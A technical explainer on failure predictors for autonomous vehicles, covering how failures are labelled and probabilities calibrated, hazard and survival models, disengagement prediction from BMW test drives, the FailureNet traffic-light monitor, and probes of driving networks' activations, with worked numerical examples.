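# Failure predictors for autonomous vehicles: estimating the probability of failure from driving sequences and using it to choose trajectories

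## What a failure predictor is and how it is trained

An autonomous vehicle's policy is the rule that converts readings from its cameras, radar and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. Today the policy is often a neural network. A failure predictor is a second model that runs alongside the policy and estimates the probability that the drive will soon go wrong. Engineers train it on driving sequences with known outcomes, some from public roads and many from simulators, and then apply it to situations whose outcome is not yet known. The estimate can trigger a warning to a human driver or help the car choose between planned paths. Engineers also use it in testing to decide which simulated drives should get more computing time.

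Researchers must define failure before they train a predictor. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) count collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the planned route. Other researchers count only collisions, or only the moments when a human had to take the wheel. A predictor trained with one definition is of little direct use for predicting failures under another.

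### The quantity to estimate

Let xₜ stand for what the car observes at time step t, let π be the policy, and let H be the horizon, the number of future steps that the prediction covers. The target is

Pr( a failure occurs in steps t+1 to t+H | x₀, …, xₜ, and π keeps driving ).

The definition also applies outside driving. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses practically the same one for a robot that steers a guidewire through the veins of the brain, with a horizon of 20 control steps, or a little under three seconds.

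The probability of failure is conditioned on the driving policy because the policy affects what happens next. If a truck brakes hard 30 metres ahead, a collision may be very unlikely with a policy that brakes early and close to certain with one that brakes late. A predictor can therefore go out of date when engineers retrain the policy, even if traffic hasn't changed. Robertshaw and colleagues list this as a limitation, since all their training runs came from one family of controllers. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by training a separate predictor for each of three driving networks, on that network's own failures.

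Another way to deal with this is to give the predictor a description of the policy version as an extra input, as Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) do in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. A third way is to average over policies, as Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) do at the robotaxi company Waymo in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. They replayed recorded road situations in simulation with several experimental planners driving, and trained a model to predict collisions and near-misses from the recorded situation alone. The resulting score measures how hard a situation is for planners of that general kind. Some of this difficulty seems to be shared by other kinds of planner. When they trained a quite different driving network and showed it the hard situations more often, its collisions fell by 15% although it used only a tenth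 of the data. This supports the ranking of situations, but doesn't show that the predicted probabilities were right for the new network.

To compare plans, the predictor must also take the plan as an input. *ReAP* (2026), a monitoring method for robot arms, therefore has two models. One estimates risk from the current image, and the other estimates the risk of carrying out the next H actions the policy proposes.

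### Why the past matters

A single camera image shows the position of the car ahead but not its speed. Two images give the speed, and three show whether it is slowing down. Many systems instead include speed and acceleration in the description of the present, so they don't need past images to work them out. Intentions are harder to include. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulates a left turn onto a through-road where each oncoming driver has a visible turn signal and a hidden intention to turn, and the two can disagree. At any one instant, a car that is about to turn may look exactly like one whose driver has forgotten to turn off the blinker. On a real road, the next second or two often shows which it is, because a driver who means to turn slows down.

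In a Markov process, the present state contains all the information relevant to the future, so knowing the past doesn't improve predictions. Past observations do help when some variables are hidden. Adding more history can't worsen the best possible prediction, but a network with too little training data may still predict less accurately with more inputs.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The best-known kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds a memory cell with learned gates that set how much old content to keep and how much new content to add, so it can retain information over many steps. Robertshaw and colleagues use a simpler variant, the gated recurrent unit, and update its hidden state with every observation from the start of a run to the latest. The length of this history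 is independent of H, the number of steps into the future.

### From recorded runs to labelled windows

Each observation in a run gives one training example. The input is the sequence up to that moment, or the last few seconds of it, and the label is 1 if a failure follows within a set time, called the horizon, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a run has one observation per second and a crash at second 24, and the horizon is three seconds, then seconds 21, 22 and 23 get a 1 and all earlier seconds get a 0. Robertshaw and colleagues label their runs this way. Liang and colleagues do too, with a horizon of two seconds, but they also give a 1 to the frame of the crash itself.

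Labels should cover more than the last frame. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) points out that a driving network's failure may already be irreversible by then, and a predictor trained only on such frames would recognise crashes that braking can't prevent. A longer window gives earlier warnings but makes the task harder. Liang and colleagues trained their predictor on two-second labels and tested it at horizons of one, two and three seconds. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen frame before a failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). For the driving network DriveTransformer, AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.833 to 0.803 as the horizon grew, while the mean warning time rose from 0.38 to 0.70 to 0.98 seconds, with missed failures counted as zero. Part of that increase comes from the measure itself, since a longer horizon includes earlier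 alarms.

Some published labels depart from the definition, which changes what the scores mean. In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark realistic collisions and close calls in simulated drives, then labeled the moments within three seconds before or after each one as 1. A model trained on these labels detects that a dangerous moment is near in time, but that moment may have just passed. This suits their purpose of finding difficult test cases in a large archive, but not a system that must warn of danger in advance. *ReAP* labels every moment of a successful run 0 and gives a failed run labels that rise linearly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This avoids having to decide when the trouble began, but the output is no longer the probability of any particular event. For example, if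 half of all runs that pass through some situation at their midpoint go on to fail, the chance of failure there is 0.5, but the average label is 0.25.

The correct labels near the end of a run depend on why it ended. Robertshaw and colleagues rightly label every step of a successful run 0, because a robot that has reached its target can no longer fail. But if a recording stops at second 30 with the car still moving, only two of the three seconds after second 28 are recorded, so a 0 there would count an unknown outcome as safe. The simplest remedy is to drop the last three examples. Liang and colleagues' simulator also ends a run when the car has been blocked for too long, which is not on their list of failures. Their rule labels the frames before such an ending 0 unless a listed failure falls within the window, even though what would have happened next is unknown.

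Neighbouring examples from one run are nearly identical, so if some are in the training data and others in the test data, a network can score well by memorising the run. Robertshaw and colleagues therefore divided whole runs into training, validation and test sets before cutting them into examples. Liang and colleagues similarly divided their 220 simulated routes, using 132 for training and 44 each for validation and testing.

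### Why the loss yields a probability

The network turns each input into a number q between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the network's weights, in many small steps, to lower the average of the cross-entropy loss

loss = −[ y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q) ],

where y is the label. If a failure did follow, the loss is −ln q, which is 0.1 for an output of 0.9 and 3.0 for an output of 0.05. Confident mistakes cost a great deal.

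The labels are all zeros and ones, so it isn't obvious that the outputs should settle on anything in between. Consider all examples that share one input, and suppose a fraction p of them ended in failure. Their average loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its slope is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the only minimum lies at q = p. Say that 29 of 400 such examples failed, a fraction of 0.0725. An output of 0.0725 gives an average loss of 0.260. An output of 0.05 gives 0.265, one of 0.15 gives 0.288, and an undecided 0.5 gives 0.693. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the lowest loss over all inputs together belongs to the network that returns the true conditional probability for each. The squared error (q − y)² has its minimum in the same place, and some researchers use it instead.

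In practice there is a complication, because failures are rare and an unadjusted network can do quite well by giving every input a low score. Both Liang and colleagues and Robertshaw and colleagues therefore multiply the loss on failures by a weight. This moves the minimum. With a weight of w on failures and 1 on the rest, the best output becomes

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p),

so that a weight of 10 turns a true risk of 0.0725 into an output of 0.44. Throwing away harmless examples has the same effect. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues trained on 5,600 simulated collisions and near-misses and 80,000 harmless cases, after cutting the harmless ones by several orders of magnitude, and they state plainly that their scores are uncalibrated by design. The order of the scores survives, since q still rises with p. That is enough for picking the safest of several paths. It is not enough for a rule such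 as "brake if the risk exceeds 5%", unless a calibration step brings the numbers back to observed frequencies.

Even a predictor trained with an unweighted loss gives the right probability only for data like its training data. In simulation, Robertshaw and colleagues' predictors raised an alarm before at least 99% of failures, with false alarms in 0.8% to 6.7% of successful runs. Elapsed time may explain some of this accuracy, because one input was how far the episode had progressed and a simulated run that hit its step limit counted as a failure. The researchers then tested the predictors on a physical model of the veins. On the harder of two routes, the average predicted risk in successful runs stayed above 50% for much of the later part. There were only 20 physical runs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap between predicted risk and actual outcomes.

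### From one step to many

The same probability can also be defined one step at a time. Under the Markov assumption, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer write v(s) for the probability of failure from state s. It is 1 if s is a failure and 0 if s is a safe end state. Otherwise it is the average of v over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. With a horizon, v also depends on the number of remaining steps n. The value v(s, 0) is 0 for any state that is not a failure, and v(s, n) is the same weighted average of v(s′, n − 1) over the possible next states s′.

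A small example has two ordinary states. Each second a car in state "clear" becomes "close" with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays clear. From "close" it crashes with probability 0.05, returns to "clear" with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays close, which leaves 0.45. With one second to go, the risk is 0.05 from "close" and 0 from "clear", since a clear car has to get close first. For two seconds:

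- from "close": 0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0725
- from "clear": 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

Feeding these two numbers back into the same formula gives the three-second risks, 0.085 from "close" and 0.012 from "clear".

The probability of failure also depends on the policy. Suppose a more cautious policy in the same example backs off sooner, so that a close car crashes with probability 0.02 and returns to "clear" with probability 0.7. The two-second risk from "close" then falls to 0.02 + 0.28 × 0.02 = 0.0256. The example needs a horizon because neither policy ever reaches a safe end state. Without a horizon, both cars eventually crash, so the probability of failure is 1 from every state.

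The recursion can also supply training targets. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) train a network on its own estimate for the next state and use the real outcome only where a run ends. Such a network can learn from a step before the run's outcome is known, but errors in its estimate for one state pass into the targets for the states before it.

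A predictor can also give the risk step by step. Let hₖ be the probability of failing in step k for a car that has survived up to then. Statisticians call it the hazard. The car survives H steps only if it survives each in turn, so

probability of failure within H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_H).

From "close", the first hazard is 0.05. The car is still close after one second with probability 0.45 and then crashes during the next second with probability 0.05, so the probability of both is 0.0225. Dividing by the 0.95 chance of surviving the first second gives the second hazard, h₂ = 0.0237. The formula then gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.9763 = 0.0725, as before. Using 0.05 for both hazards would give 0.0975, which is a third too high, because the car has often dropped back to "clear" after the first second. Even a constant hazard of one in a thousand per second gives a 97% chance of failure over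 an hour.

This form handles runs that stop early better than discarding examples does. *A Scalable Discrete-Time Survival Model for Neural Networks* (Gensheimer and Narasimhan, 2018) presents a model built for hospital patients, some of whom drop out of a study before their outcome is known. The network outputs a hazard hᵢ for each time interval i. A case that fails in interval j adds ln hⱼ to the log likelihood, which training maximises, plus ln(1 − hᵢ) for each earlier interval i. A case that drops out adds only the terms for the intervals it survived. Each term is the cross-entropy for one interval with the sign reversed, so the ordinary training procedure can be applied to each interval. In the recording that stopped at second 30, the example at second 28 now adds terms for its two known seconds and none for the third.

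*Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks* (2019) derives this likelihood on the assumption that the time of dropping out is independent of the time of failure. This holds when a recording stops because the hard disk is full, but not when a safety driver takes the wheel because a crash seems imminent. If engineers treat such takeovers as ordinary dropouts, the data will lack the most dangerous continuations and the predicted risk will be too low. One solution is to count the takeover itself as the failure.

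### Two senses of continuing a trajectory

A planner usually generates several candidate trajectories, which are possible paths for the next few seconds with a speed at every point. A failure predictor estimates the risk of each, so that the planner can choose the one with the lowest risk that still makes progress. *CoSel* (2026) calculates the probability that a car can follow a candidate without a predicted collision. For each nearby object, it combines the probability e that the object is really there with the share g of the object's predicted movements that leave the candidate free. Each object contributes a factor (1 − e) + e × g, and the product of these factors is the probability of no predicted collision. For example, a pedestrian with e = 0.8 and g = 0.9 contributes 0.92, and a car that is certainly there (e = 1) with g = 0.95 contributes 0.95. Together they give 0.874, or a failure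 probability of about 13%. Multiplying the factors treats the objects as independent. *CoSel* describes this as an approximation, because road users react to one another. The method calculates risk from predicted movements and geometry, without using failure labels.

Unlike a planner, a tester prefers the riskier states, because most simulated drives end uneventfully and computing time is better used on the ones that may not. If one simulated car is "clear", with a two-second risk of 0.005, and another is "close", the tester would rather continue the second, where a crash is 14.5 times as probable. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer also change the probabilities in the simulation itself. They multiply the ordinary probability of each next event by v at the state it leads to, and divide by v at the present state. From "clear" with two seconds left, the probability of becoming "close" is then 0.1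 × 0.05 / 0.005 = 1, and a crash in the following second is also certain, so every simulated run ends in a crash. To recover the true risk, the tester counts each of these runs as 0.005 of an ordinary one.

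## Predicting disengagements from recorded test drives

Companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads usually keep a safety driver behind the wheel, who takes over when the car gets into difficulty. Recordings of these tests therefore contain few crashes but many disengagements, where automated driving ends because the system gives up control or the driver takes it. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the carmaker BMW published a series of predictors trained on such recordings. According to the university's *New early warning system for self-driving cars* (2021), the aim is to warn the driver when the car enters a situation like those it couldn't handle before. Drivers need the warning early. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), the dissertation that brings the series together, cites a simulator study in which drivers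 who hadn't been watching the road needed up to 40 seconds to regain full control.

### The recordings

BMW supplied six months of recordings from automated test drives around Munich, on city streets and highways and in all kinds of weather. Kuhn found 2,549 disengagements in them and cut out the ten seconds before each one. He then drew the same number of ten-second clips at random from recordings without a disengagement. The 5,098 clips total 14.2 hours, which matches the 14 hours of driving reported in the project's journal article, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022). The test cars drove for far longer than that. The moments just before a disengagement therefore make up only a small part of ordinary driving, but half of the time in the clips.

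The cars recorded their speed, steering angle, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and rate of turn ten times a second. Kuhn cut each clip into 71 overlapping three-second windows and labelled each window 1 if its clip ended in a disengagement and 0 otherwise. The published figure of "seven seconds in advance" comes from this design, because the first window ends seven seconds before the clip does. Kuhn tested no earlier windows, so his results don't show whether disengagements can be predicted more than seven seconds ahead.

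The choice of harmless clips probably makes the task easier than it would be on the road. Half a minute before a takeover, a car is often in much the same traffic as at the takeover, but a good predictor should still give the earlier moment a low score. If all harmless clips come from recordings without a disengagement, the model never has to distinguish between these two moments. Kuhn kept 255 whole clips of each kind for testing, so windows from one clip stay together, but one clip from a junction can still be used for training and another from the same junction for testing.

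### A model that reads the car's motion

The first predictor in the series needs no access to the car's driving software. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained an LSTM on the car's motion and the number of objects it had detected. Using three months of BMW data, they report predicting failures up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy.

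The version in the dissertation uses all six months of data and leaves out the object count. Two LSTM layers process each three-second window both forwards and backwards, which is possible because the whole window lies in the past. Three ordinary layers then turn the result into a score between 0 and 1. Kuhn averages each score with those of the preceding three seconds so that a single outlier doesn't set off an alarm. With three-second windows, the model reached an accuracy of 78.2% and an AUROC of 0.846. Accuracy was 69.5% with one-second windows and 74.2% with five-second windows. Kuhn compared the window lengths on the test clips, so the three-second result is probably a little too high.

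Much of the model's success seems to come from using the car's speed as a cue. On average, the cars drove far more slowly before disengagements than in the harmless clips, and they began to brake about six seconds before the end. In harmless clips that the model wrongly flagged, the car was typically going about half as fast as in those it judged correctly. In the disengagements it missed, the car was going over 50% faster than in those it caught. Kuhn concludes that the network had learned to treat low speed as a sign of failure. A rule like this can separate a busy junction from an open highway without detecting anything wrong with the car's driving.

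### Adding the camera and the planned trajectory

For the camera model, Kuhn took the current image and the images from one, two and three seconds earlier, converted them to greyscale, and computed the difference between each image and the one before it. Parts of the scene that stay the same mostly cancel out, while moving objects remain visible. He stored the three difference images as the colour channels of one picture, which let him use ResNet50, an image-recognition network already trained on a large collection of photographs. He retrained only its last ten layers because a few thousand disengagements are not enough to retrain all 50 without overfitting.

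The camera model had an AUROC of 0.917 and still detected over 82% of disengagements seven seconds ahead. In Kuhn's sample images, its decisions depended mainly on traffic lights and the cars in front. According to the journal article, the camera model recognises difficult places, such as crowded intersections, several seconds in advance, while the motion model detects sudden braking or swerving just before the disengagement.

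Kuhn also tried two methods that don't learn from recorded failures. One compares the car's steering with that of a second steering network and treats disagreement as a sign of trouble. It reached an AUROC of 0.578. The other measures how much five copies of a steering network disagree, and it reached 0.635. Both are easier to set up because they need no recorded disengagements, but on these clips they were not much better than chance.

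The third source of information is the car's planned path. The BMW planner produces a new trajectory of 30 points for the next three seconds, ten times a second. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained an LSTM on sequences of these trajectories, using more than 2,600 disengagements. The idea is that successive trajectories may become inconsistent while the car is still driving straight ahead. In one example from the dissertation, the car planned to change to the left lane but stayed on the right, and its later trajectories turned left more and more sharply. Finally it planned to stop, and the safety driver took over.

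The plans also differ on average. Kuhn computed a measure of curvature from the angles between successive segments of each plan. It stayed near 25° in harmless clips but was above 45° in the last four seconds before a disengagement. A simple classifier given only the curvature and length of a single plan had an AUROC of 0.719. An LSTM given these two numbers over time reached 0.779, and one given the full plans reached 0.872. The full-plan model did better than the motion model when the disengagement was more than three seconds away, and slightly worse within three seconds of it. This is consistent with trouble appearing in the plans before it appears in the car's motion. The full-plan model needs the planner's output but, unlike some other predictors, not its internal calculations.

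To combine the models, Kuhn simply averages their scores:

P = (P_motion + P_camera + P_plan) / 3.

If the motion model gives 0.4, the plan model 0.5 and the camera model 0.9, the combined score is their average, 0.6. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, and Kuhn found that they do. He also tried learning a separate weight for each model, but this did not significantly improve the results. The following results are from a slightly larger set with 2,624 disengagements.

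| Input | Accuracy | AUROC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 78.8% | 0.852 | 3.8 ms |
| Planned trajectories | 79.6% | 0.872 | 5.9 ms |
| Camera | 85.1% | 0.915 | 59.5 ms |
| Motion and camera | 88.2% | 0.953 | 63.3 ms |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 | 69.2 ms |

Adding either of the low-compute models, motion or planned trajectories, to the camera model gives the largest gain. Once motion and camera are combined, adding the planned trajectories gives a further gain of less than one percentage point.

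### What "accuracy" means in these results

In the table, accuracy is the share of correct decisions, averaged over all time steps and over equal numbers of the two kinds of clip, so random guessing would score 50%.

Accuracy at a given time before a disengagement is the share of disengagements that the model detects, because only clips that end in a disengagement have such a time. Kuhn writes in the abstract of his dissertation that the combination of all three models detects over 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false-positive rate below 15%. Elsewhere in the dissertation, he calls the same 86% accuracy. The journal article, which combines only the motion and camera models, gives an accuracy of more than 85% seven seconds ahead at a false-positive rate of 20%. This 85% is therefore most likely a detection rate as well. If so, the share of correct decisions on balanced clips would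 be (85 + 80) / 2 = 82.5%.

A driver would want to know how often a warning is correct. That depends on how common disengagements are, which can't be determined from the balanced clips.

### How many alarms would be correct

Suppose that 1% of all windows on the road come within seven seconds before a disengagement. Out of 10,000 windows, 100 precede a disengagement and 9,900 don't. With the journal article's figures, the predictor produces

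- correct alarms: 0.85 × 100 = 85
- false alarms: 0.20 × 9,900 = 1,980.

Only 85 of the 2,065 alarms (4.1%) are correct. This rises to 5.5% with the dissertation's better figures of 86% detection and 15% false positives.

The assumption of 1% is realistic for a research prototype. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, drove a Volkswagen van with a modified version of Autoware, an open-source driving system, for 378 minutes and counted 30 disengagements. Thirty periods of seven seconds make up 0.9% of that time. The share of correct alarms falls further with a more reliable car. Seegert and colleagues cite studies of Californian test fleets that found as few as two disengagements in 10,000 miles, or one in 167 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. If the predictor kept the same detection and false-positive rates, about one alarm in 20,000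 would be correct.

At a false-positive rate of 20%, the warning is on for about 12 minutes of every uneventful hour. Since neighbouring windows overlap and the scores are averages over three seconds, the false alarms will tend to come in runs. If each run lasts ten seconds, the driver of a car like the Autoware van would get about 71 false warnings and four correct ones an hour. Most people would soon stop paying attention to the warnings. Many of the false ones would probably come in slow city traffic, where the motion model made most of its mistakes.

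False alarms would be less of a problem if the response to them were less disruptive. Kuhn suggests, as future work, that the car could drive more cautiously when the predicted risk crosses a threshold. This would spare the driver the interruptions, but at the same false-positive rate the car would still drive cautiously without need for a fifth of the time.

Engineers can also raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, but the predictor then misses more disengagements. For half of the alarms to be correct with detection still at 85%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 20% to 0.86%. A high AUROC doesn't show that this is possible, because AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and the range below 1% hardly affects that average.

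The balanced training data also inflate the scores themselves. If 1% of windows on the road precede a disengagement, training on equal numbers of both kinds has the same effect as giving failures a weight of 99. Solving the earlier formula for weighted training for the true risk p gives, for an output q,

p = q / (q + 99(1 − q)).

If the outputs match the observed frequencies in the balanced clips, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a risk of 1%, an output of 0.9 to 8.3%, and an output of 0.99 to 50%. For the motion model, Kuhn chose an alarm threshold of 0.45, or a risk of 0.8%. The alarm would therefore go off at a risk slightly below the car's average.

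### Takeovers as labels

Every disengagement has counted as a failure so far, although Kuhn notes that not all of them would have led to a crash. His data contain two kinds. The car disengages automatically when a safety check fails, for example because it is too close to another vehicle or its sensor data are too poor. The safety driver disengages it manually when a situation looks too dangerous or complex. Kuhn trains on both kinds together but suggests separating them in future. He considers manual disengagements more serious because the car would have kept driving.

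Drivers often take over as a precaution. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report their disengagements every year. Khan, LeMaster and Najm analysed the 2022 and 2023 reports for the US Department of Transportation in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2024). On average, human drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements, some of them purely out of caution. The reports don't allow a good estimate of how many were purely precautionary, because only 4% of the reports contained a distinct description of what had happened.

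Seegert and colleagues looked more closely at their 30 disengagements, all of which humans had initiated. An expert reviewed the recorded data after the drives and gave each disengagement one of five grades:

- **Critical safety failure:** without the takeover, an accident was very likely.
- **Precautionary:** the car was misbehaving but would probably have recovered.
- **Regulatory violation:** the car was about to break a traffic rule, with no immediate danger.
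- **Operational deadlock:** the car had stopped safely but couldn't find a way to continue.
- **False positive:** the car was driving safely and legally, and the takeover was unnecessary.

Six of the 30 disengagements were false positives. In three others, the software misread a red light, which counts as a regulatory violation. Going by the descriptions, another eight were deadlocks, most of them behind vehicles parked in the lane. The other 13 involved a physical threat, or the driver had some reason to see one. In one of these, the software lost track of a bus directly ahead and the van began to accelerate towards it. A predictor trained on plain disengagement labels would treat this case the same as a wait behind a parked car.

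With only 30 cases, the true share of unnecessary takeovers could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. The grades are also judgements, because nobody can observe what the car would have done without the takeover. The expert had to infer it from the recordings, without asking the drivers what they had seen. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are subjective and that context was missing.

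How much do cautious takeovers harm a predictor? Let r(x) be the probability that situation x would end in a real failure if nobody intervened. Suppose drivers take over in a fraction d of the cases that would end in failure, and in a fraction c of the cases that wouldn't. A predictor trained on takeovers then learns

Pr( takeover | x ) = c + (d − c) r(x).

If c and d don't vary between situations, and d is larger than c, this probability rises with r(x), so the predictor ranks situations correctly even though its probabilities are wrong. For example, with c = 0.01 and d = 0.95, a situation with no real risk gets a score of 1%, and one with a real risk of 5% gets 5.7%.

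But drivers aren't equally cautious everywhere. Five of the six unnecessary takeovers in the Autoware test happened while the van was approaching an object it had already detected. If c is 0.1 in approaches like these, an approach with no risk gets a score of 10%, almost twice the score of the situation with a real risk of 5%. More data won't correct this, because the network is accurately predicting what drivers do. A car that used such scores to choose its actions would inherit the same error.

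Deadlocks can make a predictor look better than it is. When a car is stuck behind a parked van, it has usually been standing still for some seconds before the driver takes over. A model that associates low speed with disengagements will easily predict this one, but the warning has little value. In the Autoware test, disengagements happened at much lower speeds than in normal driving, often near static objects and traffic lights. Kuhn does not break down the BMW disengagements by type, so it is unclear how much of the measured accuracy comes from deadlocks.

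The "harmless" labels can also be wrong. A clip without a takeover may contain a mistake that the driver didn't notice, or one that had no consequences only because the road was empty.

Using the predictor would also change the labels in its training data. If a driver takes over because of a false warning, the car records a disengagement after the warning, and a network retrained on such recordings will learn to repeat the false warning. These takeovers would also be among the recordings shared across the fleet so that every vehicle can learn from them, which the university's announcement presents as an advantage. To prevent this, engineers would have to mark takeovers that followed a warning, or collect training data from cars in which the predictor runs without showing its output to the driver.

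### Failures with known causes

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by causing the failures themselves. Buckman, Sreeram and colleagues (2023), in *Infrastructure-based End-to-End Learning and Prevention of Driver Failure*, did this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with one-tenth-scale self-driving cars in a miniature city. Their predictor, FailureNet, is part of a traffic light and monitors vehicles from outside. It receives the position and heading of each approaching car twice a second, and a recurrent network processes the most recent sequence. If the resulting failure score exceeds a threshold (0.5 in the tests), the traffic light warns other automated cars approaching the intersection.

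The team created four kinds of dangerous driver:

- **Control failure:** the software adds a regular swing to the steering and random changes to the speed.
- **Lane-detection failure:** the car perceives the outer lane lines too far to one side, so it plans a path away from the centre of its lane.
- **Speeding:** the car aims for 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.3.
- **Manual reckless driving:** a person steers the car recklessly by remote control.

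A faulty car stays faulty for the whole drive, so its label is 1 throughout, and other cars are labeled 0. Nobody has to judge whether an intervention was necessary. Unlike the BMW project's predictor, FailureNet estimates whether a car is faulty now, and a faulty car may still cross the intersection without hitting anything.

The team collected over three hours of driving. In the faulty cars, they had also switched off collision avoidance and obedience to traffic lights, which would have been easy to spot near an intersection. To keep the network from recognising faulty cars by these side effects, they recorded the training data with only one car on the road and removed the positions immediately before and after each intersection.

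Buckman and colleagues first tested FailureNet on recorded validation data and then ran it live, with one normal and one faulty car in the city. These are the results for the LSTM version:

| Type of driving | Accuracy on validation data | Accuracy when run live |
|---|---|---|
| Control failure | 97.4% | 79% |
| Lane-detection failure | 98.2% | 90% |
| Manual reckless driving | 96.3% | 95% |
| Speeding | 99.3% | 69% |
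| Normal driving | 99.1% | 84% |
| Overall | 98.4% | 84% |

Performance dropped in the last step, from recorded data to live use, even though the city, the cars and the kinds of fault were the same. The false-positive rate, the error on normal driving, rose from 0.9% to 16%. Each live test lasted only three minutes, with one prediction a second, so a few unusual stretches of driving could have shifted the figures considerably. But accuracy fell for every type of driving, and the accuracy of a network without recurrence fell even further, from 97.4% to 74% overall.

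A simple speed limit, used for comparison, detected every speeding car in the live test and raised no false alarms, while the LSTM missed 31% of the speeding predictions. But the speed limit was right only 8% of the time for the lane-detection failure, because a car can drive off-centre without driving faster. A recurrent network is worth using for faults like this one, which show up only in the shape of the path.

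Buckman and colleagues measured how well FailureNet recognised faulty cars, but not how many collisions its warnings prevented. False alarms also remain a problem even when the labels are known. The live LSTM's detection rate averaged 83% across the four faults. If one in a hundred approaching cars had such a fault, about 5% of its positive predictions would be correct, roughly the same as for the BMW predictor.

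## Predicting planner errors with and without access to the planner's internals

Disengagements are rare, and they depend on how cautious the safety driver is. Labels can also come from recordings of ordinary human driving. Engineers can run a driving model on these recordings and check at every moment whether its decision matches the human's. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used this kind of label two years before the BMW series began.

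Their driving model takes four recent camera images and the car's recent speed and steering angle, and outputs the present speed S′ and steering angle A′. If the human driver's values are S and A, the model fails at that moment when

|A − A′| ≥ Tₐ or |S − S′| ≥ Tₛ.

The failure label was 1 if this happened within the next two seconds. The strictest thresholds were 5° and 2 km/h, and the loosest were 10° and 5 km/h. A second network of nearly the same design learned to predict the label.

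The team divided about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on one part and the failure predictor on another, and tested both on the third. A network makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data, so a predictor trained on those errors would predict too few failures.

Hecker and colleagues compared having a human take over at the moments with the highest predicted risk with handing over the same amount of driving at regular intervals. With a human driving 25% of the time, they report a "safety gain" of 154% for the loosest thresholds and 19% for the strictest. They don't define the gain, but it probably compares the failures that remain under each method. Regular handovers would leave 75% of failures, so on that reading the predictor would leave 75 / 2.54 = 30% with the loosest thresholds and 63% with the strictest.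 The researchers suspect that noise in the recorded speed and steering makes the strict labels less reliable. Strict thresholds may also make failures so common that most of them can't fit into a quarter of the driving time.

The driving model disagreed with the human driver most often at intersections, partly because it had no information about where the driver was going. If the driver turned left and the model would have gone straight, the label was 1 even if both choices were safe. So the predictor learned, to some extent, to recognise intersections.

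### Probing a planner's activations

A failure predictor may not need to process the camera images again, because it can use the driving network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while turning images into a plan. A supervised probe is a small network trained to predict a failure label from these activations while the driving network's weights stay fixed. The activations may reveal difficulties that the finished plan doesn't show.

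*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, preprint, September 2026) tested whether a failure predictor needs access to the planner's internals. It studied LaneSegNet, which maps the surrounding lanes from seven cameras, and VAD, which uses camera images to plan a path of six points that the car should reach over the next three seconds.

For LaneSegNet, a frame is a failure if the average Chamfer distance between the predicted lanes and the true ones is more than 0.5 metres. Chamfer distance averages the distance from each point on one line to the nearest point on the other, in both directions. The average includes only predicted lanes that match a true one, so missed and invented lanes don't count. For VAD, under the main label, a frame is a failure if the average displacement error (ADE) is more than two metres. ADE is the mean distance between the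 six planned points and the positions of the human-driven car at the same times.

The researchers kept frames from the same scene together when they divided the training data, and used the official validation frames only for the final test. They compared each probe with a predictor that can't see the activations. For LaneSegNet, this predictor gets 167 numbers that summarise the predicted map, such as the lengths and curvature of the lanes. For VAD, it gets only 24 numbers: the navigation command, the car's own motion (the "ego state") and the coordinates of the six planned points. These are the AUROC values:

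| Failure label | Activations | Observable signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: map error above 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: ADE above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: over 1 m to the side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: final heading off by over 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: plan within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not listed |
| VAD: plan touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

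Whether the planner's activations outperform the baseline depends on what the baseline includes. On a label that combines ADE with collisions, the activations reached an AUROC of 0.844. This was higher than the command combined with either the car's motion (0.753) or the planned points (0.815), but lower than all three together (0.900).

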